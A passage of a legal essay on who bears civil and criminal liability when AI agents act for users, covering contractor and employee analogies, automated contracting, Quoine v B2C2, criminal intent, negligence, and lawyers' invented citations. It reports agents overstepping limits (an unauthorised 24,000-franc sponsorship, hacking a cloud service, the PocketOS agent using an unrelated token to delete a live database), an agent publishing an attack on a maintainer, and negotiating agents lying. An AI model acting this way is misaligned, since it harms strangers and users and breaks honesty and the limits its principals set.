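| A person followed the agent's advice | A professional relying on a consultant | The person, the developer or both, depending on what the agent disclosed about its uncertainty |

Taking a high-risk step without confirmation suggests that the agent should have stopped to ask, but it doesn't determine which row applies. A single incident can also move between rows. Yao discusses a coding agent that attacked a software maintainer in a blog post after he rejected its work. Its operator had asked it to find bugs, propose changes and blog about them, so it began like a contractor, but it moved towards a frolic when it attacked the maintainer.

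In the Davos case, Heyneman had set a goal, and buying a sponsorship is a recognisable way to get into an event. The sponsorship was therefore an unapproved means of pursuing that goal rather than a new goal. Yao compares the agent to a contractor and concludes that a general request for a speaking slot or meetings should not authorise a five-figure payment.

However, the contractor rule is about paying for injuries, and Heyneman's main problem was a promise. A contractor can bind a client to a promise if the client has given them authority, as people do when they hire a lawyer to settle a dispute. Heyneman's request probably gave no actual authority to spend 24,000 francs, since few human assistants would have read it that way. Apparent authority depends on what he conveyed to the Swiss businessman. The businessman had some reason to take the messages at face value if they seemed to come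 from Heyneman himself, but if they came from a self-described AI assistant, he should probably have checked with Heyneman first. The published accounts don't settle who the messages appeared to come from.

Using Yao's framework to protect users could also leave some victims uncompensated. A plumber who floods the flat below can pay for the damage and often has insurance, so the neighbour loses little if the client isn't liable. Software has no money, and Yao would make the developer or deployer pay instead, which works if there is a solvent company to sue. But if a hobbyist runs a free agent built by volunteers and it leaks a stranger's medical records, protecting the hobbyist may leave the stranger uncompensated. Yao accepts that strict liability, compulsory insurance or a compensation fund would work better when the liable party can't pay.

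The contractor rule also has exceptions, which Yao doesn't discuss. In both American and English law, a client can be liable for carelessly choosing an incompetent contractor, for some especially dangerous work, and for certain duties the client can't delegate. For example, a householder who hires a visibly drunk contractor to fell a tree beside a road can be liable if the tree hits a car. Someone who gives a little-known agent full control of a computer might fall under the first exception. Whether any agent is dangerous enough for the second is disputed, and if most were, the contractor rule would protect very few users.

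American courts generally look at whether someone had the right to control how the work was done, not only whether they exercised that right. Users can often interrupt an agent, forbid certain steps or require approval for every step, so they may resemble employers more than a contractor's clients. Yao could reply that a lay user's control over steps they don't understand hardly counts as control.

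Alice's agent broke into the cloud service to get her a place in a class, so it was still pursuing her goal and wasn't on a frolic. She might have to compensate the strangers if we treat the agent as an employee, but probably not if we treat it as a contractor, even though her request was the same and she was asleep either way. A court should therefore look beyond which of the two the agent resembles and consider the reasons for the rules, such as who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to pay for it. The provider had much more opportunity to prevent the harm than Alice did.

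### Contracts made by agents

Contract law has covered automated transactions for decades. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which calls a program that acts without a person's review an "electronic agent". Two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it, so a user can't get out of a purchase merely because they didn't know about it. Gervais and Nay explain that the decision to use the program for transactions supplies the necessary intent, and that the contract's validity depends on the program acting within its authorised scope.

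The drafters were thinking of programs much simpler than today's agents. A company that set a program to reorder paper whenever stocks ran low knew roughly what the program would buy. Modern agents can propose terms that nobody had in mind. Gervais and Nay ran 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, in which one agent tried to keep the price down and the other tried to maximise revenue. Every negotiation ended in a deal, and the agents proposed contract terms that their instructions hadn't mentioned.

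The agents also lied, inventing budget limits and costs to improve their bargaining position, although nobody had told them to. Gervais and Nay note that people are generally responsible for false statements their agents make within the scope of the agents' authority. If this rule extends to software, a woman who asks an agent to sell her car could be responsible when it makes up a rival bidder, even if she would never have told such a lie herself. The simulations don't show how often this would happen in ordinary sales, but telling an agent to get the best possible price gives it a reason to bluff.

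The 1999 Act offers individuals some protection against mistakes. Suppose a customer types 100 instead of 10 when ordering plates from an automated shop. The customer can cancel the effect of the mistake if the shop's system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must also tell the shop promptly, follow reasonable instructions about returning the plates, and not have benefited from them.

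This protection probably doesn't help someone whose own agent orders 100 plates. It covers errors an individual makes when dealing with another person's electronic agent, but here the user's own agent made the error. The user might argue that the agent belongs to the provider, or that the vague request was itself the error, but neither argument fits the statute well. A customer who fills in the form may therefore have more protection than one who delegates the job. The user would have to rely on the general law of mistake, the shop's returns policy or a claim against the provider.

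The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It takes effect only in countries that enact it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the Model Law attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out. But the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

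Under this rule, a shop that receives a large but plausible order for plates can usually rely on it, but a trader who notices that somebody's agent is malfunctioning can't rely on its order for 10,000 plates. If the rule applied to Heyneman, he would have to show that he could not reasonably have expected the sponsorship and that the businessman should have realised this. He would have a good chance of showing the first, but the second is uncertain. The rule suits lay users better than the American rule does because it doesn't depend on whose machine made the error. But it may protect them less over time, because such accidents become harder to call unexpected as newspapers report more of them.

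### Whose knowledge counts

A contract can fail if one side knew that the other was making a fundamental mistake. When programs make the contract, it is unclear whose knowledge matters. Singapore's highest court considered this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine cut off some of the exchange's price data. B2C2's programmer had included a fallback price for when the program lacked market data, and the program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the usual rate. The buyers were customers whose positions the exchange was closing automatically. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

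The majority held that the programs had done only what their programmers told them to, so what mattered was what B2C2's programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. Since he had not set the fallback price expecting to exploit someone else's mistake, the contracts stood. One judge, Lord Mance, disagreed. He thought the court should ask what an honest and reasonable trader would have understood on learning about the trades, and that such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

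The majority's approach is hard to apply when the only human input is a sentence. Suppose a man tells his agent to sell his bicycle for as much as it can get. The bicycle is worth £400, but a buyer mistakenly types an extra zero and offers £4,000, and the agent accepts. Nobody programmed a price, the provider's engineers did not know about the bicycle, and the seller had not thought about typing errors.

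If a court considers only what the seller knew, the buyer will almost always lose. A seller who told his agent less would seem to know less, so sellers would benefit from giving vague instructions. But the agent may have written in its reasoning that the offer was probably a mistake. The majority in the B2C2 case did not face this problem because B2C2's program followed fixed rules and recorded no reasoning. The trial judge had acknowledged that the law might need to develop for computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

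The law could treat the agent's apparent knowledge as the seller's, just as it often treats a company as knowing what its employees learn at work. This would help the buyer, but it would also attribute to the seller knowledge he never had, based on text that may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Such a rule might be tolerable for undoing a sale but would be alarming if it were used to punish him.

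Lord Mance's approach works better here because it doesn't require a programmer. When the seller wakes up and sees £4,000 for a £400 bicycle, he will know that something is wrong. Cancelling the sale costs him only a windfall, and no one has to call him dishonest. The approach could help a user whose agent offers that much, at least if the seller could see that it was a blunder. It is less useful when a price is merely bad, which is probably more common.

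### Autonomy as an excuse

Users and companies may also try to avoid responsibility by saying that the AI acted on its own. Gervais and Nay suggest five factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional: how much initiative it took beyond its instructions, whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and whether it operated in a risky setting or with vulnerable people. The factors are meant to stop each person involved from using the system's autonomy as an excuse. Gervais and Nay don't think a high score shows that the system has a mind or deserves blame.

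The factors are a limited guide to the user's own responsibility. Alice's agent showed great initiative and persistence, so a court might treat the hacking as deliberate, but that wouldn't settle whether Alice, the provider or someone else should be held responsible for it. Gervais and Nay divide responsibility by what each party controls. Developers shape the system, deployers choose its setting and safeguards, and users decide whether and how to rely on it. Lee, Ryan and colleagues caution in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (2026) that the factors are not yet part of any recognised legal test.

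Some authorities have already rejected autonomy as a complete excuse. Lee and colleagues recount that in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal refused to let the airline blame its website's chatbot as though the chatbot were a separate party. California's AB 316, signed in October 2025, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from defending a civil claim by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

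The word "used" means that AB 316 can apply to Alice as well as to the company that built her agent. But losing one defence doesn't make her liable, because the statute doesn't create strict liability and defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it or were less at fault than others. Alice could point to her standing instruction to ask before any high-impact action and to the provider's failure to make the agent follow it. Neither AB 316 nor the Singapore paper that introduced Alice sets out how to divide the loss between her and the provider.

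AB 316 may also conflict with part of Yao's framework. Yao would release a user entirely when an agent goes on a frolic, but "the agent went off on a frolic" sounds much like "the AI did it autonomously", the defence that California has abolished. A user might avoid this problem by arguing that the harm was unforeseeable or that the agent's new goal had nothing to do with the request. Both arguments depend on what the user asked for and could have expected, so the user would need to show more than that the agent acted alone.

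## Criminal intent and the user's words as evidence

A user may have to pay for harm they never wanted, but most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, which a prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt. Hacking into a cloud service is a crime, and Alice's agent did it for her benefit, but she didn't want it to happen and had no idea it would.

### Four mental states and four kinds of instruction

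The definitions in the Utah Code's *Culpability Generally* are typical of American criminal law. A person acts intentionally (many other states say "purposely") if causing the result is their "conscious objective or desire". They act knowingly if they are aware that their conduct is reasonably certain to cause the result. Recklessness again means disregarding a known risk, which must be substantial and unjustifiable. A person is criminally negligent if they ought to be aware of such a risk but aren't. Recklessness and criminal negligence both require a gross departure from ordinary care, so a slip that would support a civil negligence claim is often not a crime.

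The minimum mental state required for conviction varies by offence. If a Utah offence doesn't specify a mental state, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness, unless the legislature clearly meant to punish people regardless of their state of mind. Someone whose agent deletes a colleague's files is therefore usually safe from conviction if the danger never occurred to them.

| Instruction | Example | Mental state it suggests |
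|---|---|---|
| Names the crime | "Use this password I found to copy my ex's emails" | Intention |
| Names a goal that plainly requires a crime | "Get me a copy of next month's bar exam" | Knowledge, and often intention |
| Names a lawful goal, which the agent pursues unlawfully | "Make me lots of money" | Usually none, unless the user knew of the risk |
| Follows a warning | "Carry on", after the agent reports that it would have to guess a stranger's password | Knowledge or recklessness, if the user understood the warning |

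The bar exam request would not prove knowledge if the user honestly believed that the examiners publish the paper in advance. Lay users may persuade a jury of such a mistake more easily than experts, because they know less about how an agent could get what they want. But mistakes about the law seldom help. A user who knows that the agent will use a stranger's password, but thinks this is legal, generally has no defence.

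The effect of a warning depends on how specific it is. "Agents can make mistakes" barely warns a user about hacking, whereas a message about guessing a password describes the crime. An earlier incident can also serve as a warning. If a user's agent broke into a website last week and the user repeats the same request today without adding a limit, the user can hardly deny knowing of the risk.

### Acting through an innocent agent

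A person can commit a crime through someone who doesn't know they are taking part in it. Krook recounts *Saunders and Archer*, a sixteenth-century English case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, not knowing it was poisoned, gave it to their child, who died. The man was guilty of murder and his wife was not. Lawyers call someone in her position an innocent agent and treat the person who used them as the perpetrator. The doctrine also covers people who act on a false belief. In *Cogan and Leak* (1976), a man raped his friend's wife after the husband led him to believe that she consented, and the husband was guilty of the rape.

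*Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) describes the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy's proposal to apply this doctrine to software. The program would be the innocent agent, and the programmer or user would be the "perpetrator-via-another". A court could reach the same result by treating the program as a tool. For example, a user might trick an agent into attacking a bank by pretending that the bank has hired them to test its security. Under either approach, the user can't escape liability by pointing out that the agent did the hacking.

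However, the doctrine only makes the agent's act count as the user's. The user must still have a guilty mind. If Saunders had bought the apple in good faith, nobody in the family would have been guilty of murder. The doctrine therefore applies to users who tell the agent to commit a crime and to those who know that their goal requires one, but not to Alice.

A user who intends harm is also not excused when the agent harms the wrong target. Saunders meant to kill his wife rather than the child, but courts transfer the intention from the intended victim to the actual one. Utah's version of this rule also covers property, so a user who tells an agent to wipe a competitor's files can be guilty of intentional damage even if it wipes a stranger's files instead.

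Since May 2024, a person in Utah can also be guilty of an offence if they intentionally prompt or "otherwise" cause generative AI to commit it. StateScoop's *Utah closes potential loophole on AI-aided crimes* (2024) presents this as closing a potential loophole, presumably the argument that the software committed the crime and the user didn't. The innocent agent doctrine probably defeats that argument already. Alice would probably not be guilty under the Utah rule either. Her request did cause the hacking, so "otherwise causes" might seem to cover her when read alone, but she would still need the mental state that the offence requires.

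### Users who avoid finding out

Courts often treat people who deliberately avoid the truth as if they knew it, which is called wilful blindness. The US Supreme Court borrowed the idea from criminal law in a patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), and held that the defendant must believe that a fact is highly likely and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A typical example is a courier who accepts $5,000 to carry a locked suitcase, strongly suspects that it contains drugs, and takes care not to look.

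A user isn't wilfully blind merely because he never asks how an agent will do a job. People delegate largely so that they don't have to follow the details, and most users have no strong suspicion of wrongdoing. But suppose a salesman asks an agent for new leads, and it returns a competitor's confidential customer list and offers to explain how it got in. He replies, "don't tell me, just get the rest". He now strongly suspects unauthorised access and has deliberately avoided confirming it, so a court could treat him as knowing about it when he gave the second instruction.

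Wilful blindness fits the user's first instruction less well. The drugs are already in the suitcase when the courier decides not to look, but the agent hasn't yet chosen a method when the user types a request, so there is no fact about the method for the user to avoid learning. A user who suspects that the agent might break the law is better described as reckless, and recklessness isn't enough for crimes that require knowledge or intention. The doctrine therefore matters most once the agent has started work and the user has something to ignore. Krook raises it only for people whom an agent hires and who adopt a "don't ask questions" approach, but it seems to apply equally to users who ignore what the agent reports.

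This leaves some unattractive conduct unpunished. Like some participants in the cheating experiments, a user may hope that a vague request will produce a dishonest profit without believing that a crime is highly likely.

### Krook's mastermind scenarios

Krook writes about agents that organise crimes, partly by hiring people online to do the physical work. In one scenario, a user types "make me lots of money" and later finds that the agent has set up a pyramid scheme, with a company and weekly meetings. Krook concludes that the user isn't liable because they never intended a crime. The developer didn't intend one either, courts can't convict software, and the hired helpers are liable only if they knew what they were joining. But a user who asks an agent to help rob a bank is plainly liable.

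Krook examines five scenarios with four parties in each and finds clear liability in only one of the 20 outcomes. Ten depend on the party's knowledge, intent or negligence, and in nine the party isn't liable. This count overstates the gap in liability, because five of the nine are the AI itself and another is a user whom nobody can identify. A crime can also end in a conviction when several of its participants are innocent, as in the poisoned apple case.

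Krook's bank robber and pyramid-scheme user match the first and third rows of the table. Krook gives no scenarios for the other two rows, where a user's guilt is most likely to be disputed. Krook's argument for a gap relies on agents being unpredictable, but someone who asks for a stolen exam paper, or who types "carry on" after a clear warning, can foresee a crime without knowing how the agent will commit it.

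For a lawful request with no warning, Krook's conclusion is right about crimes that require intention, such as fraud. It is weaker for crimes of recklessness, because the user may have known about the risk without wanting the result. Krook also considers negligence but finds it hard to apply because users often can't foresee what an agent will do. Even foreseeable harm might not be enough. The English test Krook quotes, from a 1925 case about a patient's death, requires such disregard for other people's lives and safety that the conduct deserves punishment, and a lazy request to make money falls well short of that.

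Krook also considers agents that commit a bigger crime than the one requested. On this view, the user is generally responsible if the bigger crime is of the same kind and they foresaw it as possible. But Krook relies on *Chan Wing-Siu*, a 1985 case whose rule the UK Supreme Court rejected in *R v Jogee* (2016). Foresight is now evidence of intention and not a substitute for it. If a user asks an agent to read a competitor's email and it also empties the competitor's bank account, the user isn't guilty of theft merely because the possibility had crossed their mind. (Both cases involved human accomplices, so a court would have to adapt them to software.)

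Krook proposes closing the gap with a new offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards, and with strict liability for users when a risk is common knowledge. The new offence would still require a guilty mind, but Krook admits that it could burden people who test safeguards for research. Strict liability seems too harsh for lay users, because once enough newspapers had reported that agents sometimes hack, a court could convict Alice despite her instruction to ask first. Judges are unlikely to impose it without legislation, since American courts often resolve doubts about criminal statutes in favour of the accused, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

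Prosecutors may still look to charge the person most closely involved. *Operational Agency* (2026) gives the example of a fatal 2018 accident involving an Uber self-driving test car. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and instead charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. The driver's job was to watch the road, which made it easier to argue that looking away was reckless. A lay user who goes to bed while an agent works has no comparable duty and no training to recognize the danger.

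### What typed words can prove

If a crane operator drops a load on a rival, prosecutors have to infer the purpose from other evidence, such as a recent quarrel. A natural language instruction to an AI agent may state the purpose outright, and the log records exactly when the user gave it. Users can't count on keeping such records private, even if they concern legal matters. Goodwin's *AI Chatbots, Privilege, and Pitfalls* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Judge Rakoff refused to extend attorney-client privilege to a defendant's exchanges with an AI tool. The defendant, Heppner, had argued that the prompts included information from lawyers and that the lawyers later received the results.

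But a user's typed words can misrepresent their intent. A programmer who writes "kill all the children" may want to stop processes started by another program, and a novelist may ask how to poison someone for a plot. People disagree even about what ordinary requests mean. In Köbis and colleagues' language study, independent raters saw more requests for cheating than the writers' own accounts implied.

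Jokes are riskier with an agent than with a chatbot. A traveller who types "hack the airline if you have to" may only be expressing irritation, but an agent might act on it. If the traveller was joking, they did not intend to hack anybody. A prosecutor could still argue that the traveller was reckless if they knew that the agent could hack and might take them literally.

The prosecution of Jonathan Rinderknecht, whom authorities accused of starting the fire that became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles in January 2025, shows how hard chat records can be to interpret. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect's Vision of Burning City* (2026) reports that jurors heard he had repeatedly asked ChatGPT for images of a city in flames, months before the fire, and cursed at it for calling the scenes too violent. *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs* (Thubron, 2026) reports that he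 also asked why he was so angry all the time, and whether he could be responsible for a fire his fallen cigarette had caused. The images could be a fantasy of arson or a comment on inequality, and the cigarette question could be honest worry or preparation for a false excuse.

An investigator told the court that he had reviewed thousands of the defendant's ChatGPT conversations, according to Newsday. A prosecutor with that many conversations to choose from will probably find something sinister in many people's records. The first jury split 10 to 2 in favour of acquittal in June 2026, and the judge declared a mistrial. One juror said afterwards that the logs proved nothing and that she talked to the chatbot all the time.

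A second jury convicted Rinderknecht of two arson counts on 20 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California man found guilty of starting deadly Palisades Fire*). Jurors cited his own testimony as key evidence, according to *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial* (Eastman, 2026), a post on a conservative legal blog. The conviction doesn't show that the chats persuaded anyone.

Chat records have been clearer in other cases:

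| Case | What the user typed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Jaswant Singh Chail, England | Told a Replika chatbot that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen | Police caught him at Windsor Castle with a crossbow; he pleaded guilty and received nine years in 2023 |
| Darren Zhou, Florida | Planned his ex-girlfriend's murder with ChatGPT | OpenAI reported him to the FBI; he made a plea deal on charges including threats and cyberstalking |
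| Ryan Schaefer, Missouri | Consulted ChatGPT after damaging 17 vehicles | Pleaded guilty and received probation |

Krook describes Chail's messages, CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* covers Zhou, and Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026) covers Schaefer. All three men pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide what their words meant. Chail had also taken a crossbow to the castle, which made an innocent interpretation unlikely. Schaefer's messages came after the damage, so they are better evidence that he did it than of what he intended beforehand. Asking for help with a cover-up can still affect sentencing. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 131* lets a judge treat the knowing use of AI to plan, commit or conceal a crime as a reason for a heavier sentence.

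These men were talking to chatbots, and they committed their crimes themselves. When someone instructs an agent, typing the instruction can be both the criminal act and evidence of intent. The prosecutor must still prove the same mental state as for a crime committed by hand, so natural language mainly changes how intent is proved. The user's words help the prosecutor most when they name the crime. If the user names only a lawful goal, the log may contain nothing about the unlawful method except the agent's own steps. After a warning, the log may show the user's reply but not whether the user understood the warning.

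The same records can also clear a user. An operator accused of moving a lever on purpose can rarely produce a statement of what they wanted that was written before anything went wrong. Alice has her standing instruction that the agent ask before any high-impact action, which would probably be the best evidence in her defence.

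## The care expected of lay users and trained operators

Alice's standing instruction might keep her out of prison, but the strangers whose data leaked could still sue her for negligence. The court would then compare what she did with what a reasonable person would have done in her place, and her intentions would hardly matter. The outcome would depend heavily on whether the court assumes that a reasonable person knows as little about agents as most people do or as much as an engineer.

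### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose a man gives an AI agent control of his heating and, before going away in January, tells it to save as much money as it can. It turns the heating off, a pipe freezes and bursts, and the water ruins the flat below. To win compensation, the neighbour must show that the man broke a duty of care he owed her, and that the breach caused damage of a foreseeable kind.

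Courts have long recognised a duty not to damage other people's homes, but a duty is much harder to establish when a stranger loses only money. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut the power to an English factory. The factory recovered its losses on the metal spoiled in its furnace, but not the profit on metal it couldn't process while the power was off. American courts set similar limits. If an agent crashes a small shop's website and the shop loses a day's trade, the shopkeeper may have no negligence claim, however careless the user was.

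American courts sometimes judge carelessness using a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If an unheated flat has a 1 in 50 chance of flooding the one below, and a flood would cost £10,000, the expected loss is £200, so leaving the heating on low for £30 would be worthwhile. Courts rarely have such figures, but the formula shows why they can demand some precautions more readily than others. Telling an AI agent to keep the flat above 10 degrees takes a few seconds, whereas checking on the agent every hour for a fortnight would seriously disrupt the user's holiday.

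For a user to be liable, their carelessness must also have caused the harm. In *Barnett v Chelsea* (1969), a hospital doctor sent away a man who had drunk poisoned tea, and the man died. The hospital wasn't liable, because he would have died even with proper treatment. Similarly, a user who approves a step without reading the prompt is careless, but if the prompt showed only "send report.csv", reading it might not have prevented the harm.

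When users suffer the loss themselves, as Davidov and Heyneman did, and claim against the provider, a court may reduce their compensation if they were careless.

### Inexperience and special skill

In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a farmer stacked hay near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that it might catch fire, and he answered that he would chance it. The hay caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his judgment, and shouldn't suffer for lacking great intelligence. The court held him to the standard of a person of ordinary prudence, because a standard based on each person's own judgment would vary from person to person as much as the length of their feet.

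Inexperience doesn't lower the standard of care. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver hit a lamp post and broke the kneecap of the friend who was teaching her. The English Court of Appeal expected her to drive as well as a competent, experienced driver, but halved her friend's compensation because he had shared control of the car. Lord Denning accepted that a learner who does her best isn't morally at fault, but thought she should be liable because she was insured and the risk should fall on her. A lay user could therefore lose a negligence case without deserving much blame.

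Special skill, by contrast, counts against a person. Under the Third Restatement of Torts, a summary of American law that courts often follow, a court takes above-average skill or knowledge into account when it judges someone's care. Under the Second Restatement, people who practise a profession or trade must show the skill that its members normally have. A plumber who knew the pipe ran along a freezing outside wall would have less excuse than his neighbours for letting an agent turn off the heating, even on holiday. If Davidov is a developer, a court could likewise expect him to use what he knew about deletion commands.

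Beginners get no allowance for knowing less than most people, but a lay user still meets the standard if an ordinary careful person would have made the same mistake. That may often be the case, since the studies described earlier suggest that many users misunderstand what agents can do. This protection will probably shrink as people gain experience, because by 2036 an ordinary careful person may no longer make mistakes that seem natural in 2026.

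### Driving a car or using an appliance

American courts usually judge children by the care one can expect of a child of the same age, but they hold a child who drives a car to the adult standard. They expect competence from every driver, partly because a bad driver can kill strangers who had no say in who was driving.

Courts can be more forgiving about small jobs at home. In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), a householder fitted a new door handle, which came off in a visitor's hand and made him fall. The English Court of Appeal expected the householder to show the skill of a reasonably competent carpenter doing that job, but not to meet the standards a professional might promise a paying customer. He had met the lower standard, so he wasn't liable. Using an appliance requires even less skill. Someone boiling a kettle has to keep it away from a toddler but doesn't have to understand the thermostat.

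Companies sell agents to anybody, with no test of skill, much as they sell appliances. But unlike a kettle, an agent can write to strangers and spend money, and like a car, it can harm people who never agreed to its use. That is a good reason to expect more care from an agent's user than from a kettle's. However, driving has a test, a published code and compulsory insurance. Agents have nothing similar, so a court would struggle to say what a competent user does, and Lord Denning's point about insurance mostly wouldn't apply.

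Setting the standard of care by the task would make more sense than choosing one analogy for every agent. Asking an agent to sort your holiday photographs is like using an appliance, while asking it to run a payroll for 30 people is closer to driving. Under the Second Restatement, an act can be negligent if the person lacks the competence that a reasonable person would realise it requires. Anybody can see that adjusting a relative's insulin pump requires competence, so a lay user who told an agent to do it would be careless even if the instruction were perfectly worded. Few people would see the same danger in telling an agent to "free up some space on this computer".

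### The user's separate decisions

A user can be careless in deciding which agent to use, what it can access, what to ask it to do, how closely to watch it, and how to respond when something looks wrong. A claimant needs to prove only one careless decision that caused the harm.

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent attacked Scott Shambaugh online after he rejected its code. Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. His account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, includes an unverified statement by the agent's anonymous operator. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that there was no agent. If the statement is true, some of the operator's decisions were worse than others.

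Choosing OpenClaw was probably not careless in itself. American courts hold people liable for lending a car to someone they know is drunk. By analogy, a user might be careless in choosing an agent known to attack people, but nothing suggests this operator knew of any such history. The operator did switch between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

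The operator protected their own personal data by running the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, but the agent could still publish anything about other people. Someone who takes precautions against harm to themselves will find it hard to argue that they never considered that the agent could be dangerous.

The agent's task, fixing bugs in scientific software, was harmless, but its personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down". The agent was able to edit the file, and the operator says they don't know when some of the lines appeared. Shambaugh was struck mainly by how ordinary the file was, since it contained none of the tricks that people use to get round a model's safeguards. A court might think the tone unwise, but few people would read the file and expect a personal attack.

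The operator's conduct is hardest to defend on supervision. They told the agent to blog frequently so that they could read the blog instead of receiving messages. When the agent reported comments from other people, they usually replied along the lines of "you respond, dont ask me". They didn't read the attack before the agent published it. Reviewing each post before publication would have taken a few minutes and required no knowledge of programming.

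After the attack, the agent told the operator about the negative reaction. The operator replied, "you should act more professional", and left the agent running for six days. This response can't have caused the original post, but it could make the operator responsible for any further harm from leaving the post online, much as the farmer in *Vaughan v Menlove* was held liable after ignoring his neighbours' warnings.

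Yao would make the operator's liability depend on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs. Yao thinks an informed choice to let an agent act alone can count against a user, but that allowing it to send replies doesn't authorize it to invent damaging claims about somebody. Yao would still call the system's design defective if it let the agent make such claims without a specific warning or a fresh check.

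Shambaugh's natural claim would be for defamation, where American law treats carelessness differently. A private person must generally prove that the defendant was at least negligent about whether the statement was true, but a public figure must prove that the defendant knew it was false or seriously doubted it. If a court decided that Shambaugh was a public figure in open-source software, not having read the post might help the operator, unless they had deliberately avoided the truth.

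The operator evidently had technical experience, since they knew how to set up a virtual machine and scheduled tasks. But their clearest fault was letting a machine publish without supervision, and someone who had never written code would have been just as much at fault for doing so.

### Lawyers and the public using the same text box

Lawyers use the same chatbots as everybody else, and American courts have had to deal with the results since *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. Two lawyers filed a brief containing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending them after their opponents and the judge couldn't find them. The judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty. They had used ChatGPT as a chatbot rather than an agent, because they filed the brief themselves, but the case shows how a user's training affects what courts expect.

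The federal rule on court papers requires anyone who signs a filing, including people who represent themselves, to first make a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports it. But the official notes to the rule list legal training among the factors a judge may consider when choosing a sanction. If a lay person and a lawyer cite the same invented case in their filings, both have broken the same duty, and the judge can punish the lawyer more severely.

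Self-represented people account for most of the known cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that a database maintained by the lawyer Damien Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases at the start of June 2026, about 60% of them involving people without a lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, reports that the database listed 1,492 by October, 885 involving self-represented people and 587 involving lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database covers court decisions, not the larger number of fake citations that never led to one. Nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI, so the figures can't show which group is more careful.

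The median fine for lawyers was $3,000 among those that Vaquill counted, but courts can impose much heavier penalties. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that on 24 November the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended another lawyer indefinitely. She had cited four invented cases and, when a federal judge asked for copies, sent 1,395 pages that included none of them. She had also neglected several clients, so the invented cases alone don't explain the penalty.

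Courts often give more weight to how lawyers respond when a mistake is discovered than to the mistake itself. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), an appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility. The operator of Shambaugh's agent would have fared poorly if judged on their response.

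Clients are lay people who depend on how their lawyers use AI. In the Ohio lawyer's case, the federal judge declined to hold the lawyer's client in contempt. But Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge imposed sanctions that ended a case over a lawyer's false citations. A client can lose a case this way without using AI themselves.

Knowing about the danger doesn't reliably prevent it. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed invented quotations attributed to real cases. The firm had trained more than 200 employees in using AI. When somebody told him about the quotations, he removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 and did not penalise the firm. Specialised software also makes errors. UNC Law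 Library cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17 to 33% in AI research tools that look up real legal sources.

Yao compares a lawyer using AI to a professional who takes advice from a consultant and has a duty to question it. The company that made the system might share the blame if its screen presented invented cases as genuine search results, but not if it clearly told the lawyer to check them. The duty is reasonable for lawyers because they can open a database and read the case in minutes. Someone fighting an eviction alone may not know where to look, or may find the case and misunderstand it. In Hand's formula, training reduces the burden of checking (B), so the law can expect more checking from people who are trained.

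### The PocketOS deletion

Technical skill didn't protect PocketOS, the company whose agent deleted its live database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.6, then among the best models available. The agent ran into a problem with login details in the test environment and decided to solve it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a way to do so and found an access token, a kind of digital key, in an unrelated file. It then sent one command to Railway, the company that hosted the database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

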